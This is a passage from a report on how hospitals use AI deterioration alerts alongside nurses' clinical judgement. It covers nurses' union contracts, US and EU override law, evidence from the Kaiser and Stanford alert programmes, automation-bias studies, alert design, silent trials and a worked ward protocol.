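Nurses put some of these protections into contracts in 2026. On 12 January nearly 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an affiliate of National Nurses United, began a 41-day strike at the Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital systems. Penman-Lomeli (2026), in *New York City nurses win after largest nurse strike in city history*, writes that nurses at eight other hospitals won protections against AI without striking.

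Gothamist read agreements from all three systems. Each lets nurses use their clinical judgement to override AI recommendations, and lets them raise concerns about AI or other technology without repercussions. If AI shrinks the workforce, management must meet the union to discuss the effects.

On this reading, the promise of no repercussions covers nurses who raise concerns but doesn't clearly cover a nurse whose override leads to a bad outcome. Euronews (2025) reported that the parent union wanted more, seeking protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. The override clause alone wouldn't have resolved the Nevada dispute, because the charge nurse could have said she was using her own clinical judgement when she followed the alert.

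The clause on jobs is weaker still. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees" at NewYork-Presbyterian, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026) quotes this wording and was published on a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders. Schreiber's objection that the clause promises talks and not jobs is fair.

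A dispute soon tested Montefiore's similar clause. The hospital planned to lay off 12 nurses whose job was to persuade insurers to cover patients' care. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) says Montefiore was replacing them with AI in breach of the new contract. Montefiore laid them off in July but told Prism (2026) that the software had not replaced them and was a nonclinical tool for paperwork. These nurses didn't answer ward alerts, but the case shows how easily an employer can dispute whether AI caused a change.

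Other contracts are meant to give nurses a say before a hospital starts using a tool. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, says an earlier agreement at South Shore University Hospital lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars new AI without the union's approval, according to National Nurses United. Arguments there have continued, with a Mission nurse among those who criticised the scheduling software Timpani in 2026.

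### What the law requires

US federal law deals mainly with the software and barely addresses the nurse who uses it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the exemption in guidance it revised in January 2026. Software that warns staff of an emergency such as sepsis generally falls outside the exemption, partly because staff have little time to review its reasoning.

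These rules apply to the companies that make the software. They encourage designs that nurses can question, but they don't give nurses a right to override an alert, and they don't stop hospitals from making the response compulsory.

Some state laws protect nurses' judgement without mentioning AI. Texas bars employers from punishing a nurse for refusing to do something that would break the state's nursing rules, if she gives that reason when she refuses. A Texas nurse in Hart's position might be protected, but one who silently ignored an alert would not be. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary when a health insurer uses AI in coverage decisions. It does not apply to alerts on a ward.

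The European Union's AI Act is more direct about overriding. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias and requires that these people be able to remain aware of it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

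The EU AI Act doesn't require the overseer to be the bedside nurse, so a hospital might comply even if only a physician could reject a sepsis alert. It also doesn't protect a nurse from discipline for a wrong override. For AI in medical devices, the oversight duties were due to start in August 2027, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to August 2028.

### How far a right to override should go

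An unrestricted right to override would protect nurses who refuse a dangerous order, but it would also let nurses ignore accurate alerts. The potential harm of an override depends on whether the nurse is refusing to look at a patient or to give a treatment.

In the earlier example where the nurse's worry and the score were independent, 99 of the 110 alerts were for patients the nurse wasn't worried about, and 6 of those patients deteriorated. If she could dismiss alerts without looking at the patient, the alerts wouldn't help those 6. Checking all 99 for two minutes each would take 198 minutes, or about ten minutes a day on a 25-bed ward, which is little time for a chance to catch 6 of the 20 patients who deteriorate. If the software sends five alerts for each patient, the checks take about 50 minutes a day, and nurses have a much better case for refusing some of them.

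In 2024, 404 Media reported Kaiser Permanente's own estimate that its alert system saves 500 lives a year. Nurses were protesting against the company's use of AI at the time. The true figure may be much lower, and an alert can save a life only if someone responds to it.

A nurse has a stronger claim to refuse a treatment, because giving it may do irreversible harm. Refusing is safest when someone who can order an alternative is close by. Hart's patient was lucky that a physician overheard the argument. On a night ward where the physician is an hour away, withholding fluids from an ordinary septic patient could be more dangerous than giving them. The right to refuse should therefore come with a duty to call a physician immediately and the authority to insist that one responds.

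Hospitals should judge an override by what the nurse knew and did at the time. Suppose a nurse overrides alerts only when she has examined the patient and knows a fact that cuts the risk to 2%. About one in 50 of these patients will still deteriorate. If the hospital punishes her for that one, every nurse on the ward has a reason to follow the other 49 alerts, even though they are false. The hospital can still discipline a nurse who never examined the patient, or who had doubts and called nobody.

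Punishing bad outcomes also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. In Black Book's August survey, a third of nurses said they had become less willing to report a near miss.

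## How to design and test alerts around nurses' judgement

A hospital using a risk score must decide who receives its alerts, what that person must do and what appears on the screen. These choices may matter as much as the score's accuracy. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, includes 12 studies that measured survival on wards using continuous monitors with alerts. Survival improved in five and did not change significantly in seven. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* attributes any benefit to the whole system, including the rules for muting alerts and how staff must respond.

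### Who receives the alert first

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in its 21 Northern California hospitals, sends alerts to nurses who work off-site. Every hour, it estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, an off-site nurse reads the chart and decides whether to contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and calls the physician, who may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation.

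In the pilot at two hospitals, ward staff could see the scores. *What do we do after the pilot is done* describes how Kaiser then removed the scores from their screens and routed them through the remote nurse. Gabriel Escobar, who led the evaluation, said in Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) that this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

The other 19 hospitals started the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals that had not yet started it.

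| | Programme running | Programme not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for illness, age and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated that the programme avoided 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831), which appears to be the basis of Kaiser's claim of 500 lives saved a year. Their rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 stays, applied to about 153,000 stays a year, gives about 460. The Joint Commission's *Eisenberg Award Recipients*, which honours the programme, gives 550 to 3,020 lives saved over four years.

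The study has real weaknesses. It did not randomise patients, and only the first three hospitals started in a random order. Deaths fell, but the researchers found no clinically significant change in the treatments patients received or in how staff measured vital signs, so they can't explain how the programme worked or rule out a wider change in hospital culture. Patients who never reached the threshold also went to intensive care slightly less often after the programme began, which suggests that something else was improving too. But mortality among those patients hardly changed, which makes it more plausible that the programme helped the flagged patients and suggests that attention to them did not harm the others.

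Later reports mostly describe how the programme runs. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports that rapid response nurses must act on an alert within three hours and do so more than 90% of the time. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* summarises a later Kaiser analysis of 11,723 cases and controls, which credits the programme with more proactive care of high-risk patients and more consistent work by response teams.

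The Kaiser nurse Elven Mitchell estimated that half the alerts are false, which is compatible with the study if he was describing this system. A patient exactly at the 8% threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Half of the alerts reaching the hospital could be correct only if the remote nurses filter out many false ones, or if Mitchell counts alerts for patients who needed help but not intensive care as correct.

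His stronger objection is that checking the alerts takes nurses away from other sick patients. The hospitals in the study always had a rapid response nurse on duty with no patients of her own. According to AHRQ, this took 4.2 full-time posts per hospital, enough to cover the 168 hours in a week at 40 hours per post. By the study's figures, each hospital had fewer than two newly flagged patients a day. A hospital that copies the remote team without funding the extra nurse will pass those checks to ward nurses who are already busy.

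A remote nurse also sees only the chart, so she might dismiss an alert about a patient who looks grey. At Kaiser's threshold, the model catches only 49% of the patients who deteriorate, so the ward still needs a way to call for help without an alert. Remote alerts can also be impersonal. Wells and Park describe a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences. While she is in one patient's room, a virtual nurse interrupts and tells her to check another patient. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. A bedside nurse should at least be able to call back and explain what the chart leaves out.

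St. Luke's, a Pennsylvania health system, sends most alerts to a remote nurse but can send urgent ones straight to the critical care team. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026) describes a nurse who had just noticed a patient's fast heart rate when a critical care doctor rushed in. Alerting the team directly saves time, but the doctor arrives before the nurse can form or share a view. St. Luke's reports 34% fewer cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024, but this before-and-after figure has no comparison group.

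The scores may also help charge nurses. Charge and bedside nurses used risk information from CHARTwatch, a Canadian alert system, to decide whom to monitor and how to assign patients, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

### Getting the nurse and physician to confer

Stanford Hospital alerts the nurse and the physicians at the same time. In the process described in a Stanford handout, the model first flags a patient whose chance of deteriorating in the next 6 to 18 hours is above 20%. The patient's nurse and a second nurse assess the patient and check whether the alert makes sense. The patient's nurse then talks to the physicians, in person or by phone, about the nurse's concerns, the likely cause and what to do.

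Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated this arrangement in 9,938 patients. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. These patients are much alike, except that only scores above the threshold set off an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason.

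Among 963 patients near the threshold, the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was an estimated 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. For example, if 30 in 100 patients just below the threshold had such an event, about 20 in 100 just above it would. Armitage (2024), in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*, an article on Stanford's website, calls this a "10.4% decrease", which in that example would mean only about 3 fewer events per 100 patients.

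The design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but the estimate covers only borderline patients. Hakimzada, a physician who reviewed the study for *The Hospitalist*, notes that deaths did not fall, that the study took place at one hospital and that it tested the model and the conversation together. The outcome is also ambiguous because a nurse who agrees on a plan with a physician early may not need to call the rapid response team. Fewer calls therefore don't always mean that fewer patients got worse, and at RWJBarnabas, calls rose while deaths fell.

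Conferring takes at least three people's time. When Stanford tested the model on past patients, about 20% of those it flagged deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, so most conversations would be about patients who would not deteriorate in that time. Ron Li, the study's senior author, thinks the model is accurate enough to justify a conversation. Sending an emergency team each time would be harder to justify.

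### Recording worry before seeing the score

A nurse who records how worried she is before she sees the score has to think about the patient for herself. Psychologists call this kind of step cognitive forcing. She can then compare the score with her own judgement, and the hospital has a record of that judgement from before the score could influence it.

The evidence for having nurses record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's score is indirect. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, physicians rejected most of the dangerous advice, but they had all chosen their own doses first, so the experiment can't show that the order helped. Everett and colleagues varied the order, and clinicians benefited from the AI either way. Neither study involved ward nurses.

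Committing to a rating first could also make a nurse too slow to change her mind. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that advice may not influence experts if it arrives after they have formed a judgement. Hospitals should therefore let nurses revise the rating freely and keep both versions, so that changing it doesn't look like admitting a mistake.

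The time needed to record nurses' judgement depends on what they record. If a single rating from 0 to 4, like the Mayo Clinic's, takes ten seconds per patient, nurses on a 25-bed ward spend about four minutes on it each shift. If scoring all nine DENWIS indicators takes a minute per patient, they spend 25 minutes. The short rating is more realistic to use for every patient, and nurses can score the indicators when they are worried. They should do the rating early in the shift, because having to fill in a form before seeing an urgent alert would delay help.

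### When the software withholds a prediction

Some developers want to use selective prediction, in which software stays silent when its prediction is likely to be wrong. This relies on clinicians then judging the patient as they would without the software, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that they don't.

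The researchers gave 259 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and the clinicians chose treatments. They worked on three cases without AI and then six with it. Some, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of doubtful ones. The table covers only the doubtful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

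| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more needed ones, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for the other 78. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so practice with AI may not be the reason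 for the difference.

The experiment's conditions favoured the idea, because the researchers knew every diagnosis and withheld all the wrong predictions, which no hospital could do. On the other hand, the clinicians couldn't examine the patient.

On a ward, a blank space or a green icon could mislead a nurse in the same way. When missing data make a score unreliable, the screen should show what is missing and what to do about it, such as "No score: no breathing rate since midnight. Take a full set now." This requires an extra round of measurements, and nurses will learn to ignore the message if it appears too often.

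### What to put on the screen

An alert that reads only "high risk" leaves the nurse to work out why. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and health care lab at Johns Hopkins, argued in Scientific American that software should work like a well-trained team member, and that staff won't use software that disrupts their work or that they can't understand.

Sivaraman and colleagues designed eight "reasoning cues" to study what kinds of information help clinicians treat sepsis. The cues included unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done and a recommended plan. One prototype let physicians pick a plan and see the predicted risk that the patient would then need a second drug. The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud while working through difficult cases.

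Some cues helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the data, while others led them to consider alternatives or to prefer one plan. They valued a cue when it fitted the decision they were making at that moment and added something they didn't already know. A think-aloud study can't show whether patients would do better, and a ward nurse usually has to decide whether to call someone, which is a simpler question.

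For that question, "24 breaths a minute, up from 16 at noon" is more useful than a score alone, because the nurse can check it in a minute. In the Ohio State experiment, though, the marked data had little influence when a bold prediction appeared beside it. A hospital could test whether it helps to show the changed measurements before the prediction.

The screen should also show how often the alert is right on that ward, in plain numbers such as "about 2 in 10 patients with this alert got worse within 18 hours". It should give the time of the oldest measurement used in the score and list what the model can't take into account, such as skin colour, speech and what the patient says. Every added line makes the alert slower to read, so other details can go on a second screen.

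Teaching nurses to question the software may also help, but there is little evidence for any particular method. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) presents a seven-part bedside guide for this purpose. Thirty-one professionals rated its relevance at 0.78 on average, below the 0.90 target, and it still needs testing on wards.

### Testing before launch

Testing should start with a silent trial, in which the software scores the hospital's own patients but the staff treating them don't see the results. The hospital can then count how many alerts each ward would get, how many would be right, and how many would come before the nurse's own call. It should break the results down by ward, skin colour and language. If nurses record their worry during the same months, the hospital can also measure how often they catch patients the score misses. It needs that figure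 to decide when a review is worth the cost.

A silent trial needs more patients than one ward can supply. The margin of error for sensitivity (s) measured on n deteriorating patients is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

If sensitivity is 60%, the margin of error is 21 percentage points with 20 such patients and 10 points with about 92. The Dutch surgical wards in Douw and colleagues' study had about 34 serious events each, so to reach 92 a hospital would have to pool several similar wards or use past records, as Edelson and colleagues did at Yale New Haven.

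Silent alerts can also provide a comparison group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York, in which the software created alerts for everyone but sent them for only one group. The researchers did not randomise the patients. A hospital that can't switch on alerts in every ward at once could draw lots to decide which wards go first, which costs almost nothing and makes the comparison much fairer than Kaiser's.

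A silent trial can't show how staff will react, so the hospital should next test nurses and software together. Given the Ohio State results, the test should include cases where the software is right, mediocre and badly wrong. Suppose 24 of the hospital's own nurses each judge 12 past cases, four of each kind, and see the alert in half of them. That gives 288 judgements, or 48 for each kind of case with the alert and 48 without. The difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the test could detect a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

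Jabbour and colleagues told their participants to expect nine cases to take about 20 minutes. At that pace, the whole test would take about 11 hours of nursing time, less than one 12-hour shift. The cases should include what a nurse would see at the bedside, perhaps in a short video, because otherwise the test leaves out the nurse's main advantage.

Hospitals should also answer the practical questions nurses will ask. Before UC Davis introduced the BioButton, Melissa Beebe and her colleagues wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to its alerts and how it would work on different body types. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said he first staffed his team with doctors but no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first.

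### After launch

Each alert should have a short record of the nurse's earlier worry rating, what the nurse did and why, and what happened to the patient in the next 24 hours. Nurses should pick the reason from a short list, whether they follow the alert or override it. Managers should keep these records out of performance reviews, because nurses who fear discipline will pick the safest reason instead of the true one.

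An override log covers only patients with an alert. To find errors of omission, reviewers must also examine the patients who deteriorated without one and ask whether staff had checked them less often because the score was low. They should also look for errors of commission, such as giving unneeded fluids after a false alert.

Muting alerts needs similar care, since Tuttle and colleagues found that eight hours of silence after an alert could hide later correct ones. Hospitals could instead mute an alert only after a nurse has examined the patient, and end the silence early if the score climbs. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, researchers there are now studying patients whose scores are rising rapidly.

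Someone on every shift must be able to turn the alert off. In Wells and Park's composite story, the nurse spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the scheduling system. Turning off a deterioration alert is also risky, because staff may have come to rely on it. The ward therefore needs a fallback that staff still practise using, such as NEWS2.

### A worked protocol for one ward

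This protocol is our own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the invented 25-bed ward and the example in which the nurse's worry and the score are independent. The response times are starting points for hospitals to adjust.

Before launch, the ward joins several similar wards in a three-month silent trial, while nurses record their worries about patients. The hospital chooses a threshold that produces five or six alerts a day on this ward. Twenty-four nurses take the joint test. If a badly wrong alert makes their judgements much worse, the hospital changes the display and repeats the test. The wards then start in random order.

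Once the alert is live:

1. The nurse rates her worry about each patient from 0 to 4 after first seeing them on the shift, and then opens the score. A rating of 2 or more counts as worry. Urgent alerts appear at once, whether or not she has done the rating.
2. If there is an alert and she is worried, she and the physician confer within 15 minutes and the physician examines the patient.
3. If there is an alert and she isn't worried, she looks at the patient within 30 minutes, checking breathing, skin and speech, and repeats any old measurements. If anything seems wrong, she goes to step 2. Otherwise she records why, and the alert stays quiet for the rest of the shift unless the score rises.
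4. If she is worried and there is no alert, she asks for a review anyway. She doesn't need to name a cause.
5. If the software can't produce a reliable score, the screen tells her which measurement to take.
6. If the physician doesn't respond in time, she calls the rapid response team.

The table assumes ten minutes for each conversation and review, and two minutes for each bedside check.

| | Times a day | Nursing minutes a day |
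|---|---|---|
| Worry ratings | 50 | 8 |
| Alert and worry | 0.5 | 5 |
| Alert, no worry | 5 | 10 |
| Worry, no alert | 2.4 | 24 |
| **Total** | | **47** |

That is less than half a percent of the ward's 180 nursing hours a day, plus about half an hour of a physician's time. Of the 20 patients who deteriorate in 20 days, ten get a physician's review because the nurse was worried, and the bedside checks give the nurse a chance to catch another six. The remaining four have neither an alert nor a worried nurse, so they depend on routine rounds, later changes in the score or the nurse's view, and patients and families speaking up.

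Once a month, a ward nurse, a physician and an analyst compare the log with these expected numbers. If many more than six patients deteriorate after an alert that didn't worry the nurse, they check whether the two-minute looks are happening and are long enough. If nurses' worry adds little to the score, they reconsider how many reviews it should trigger.

The charge nurse can pause the alert immediately if a fault sends the ward many false readings, and then tells the named person on call for the software. The hospital switches the alert off if the ward gets more than twice the expected number of alerts for a week, or if the monthly review finds that following it has harmed patients more often than it has helped them. Staff go back to NEWS2 until the hospital has found the cause and repeated the silent trial.
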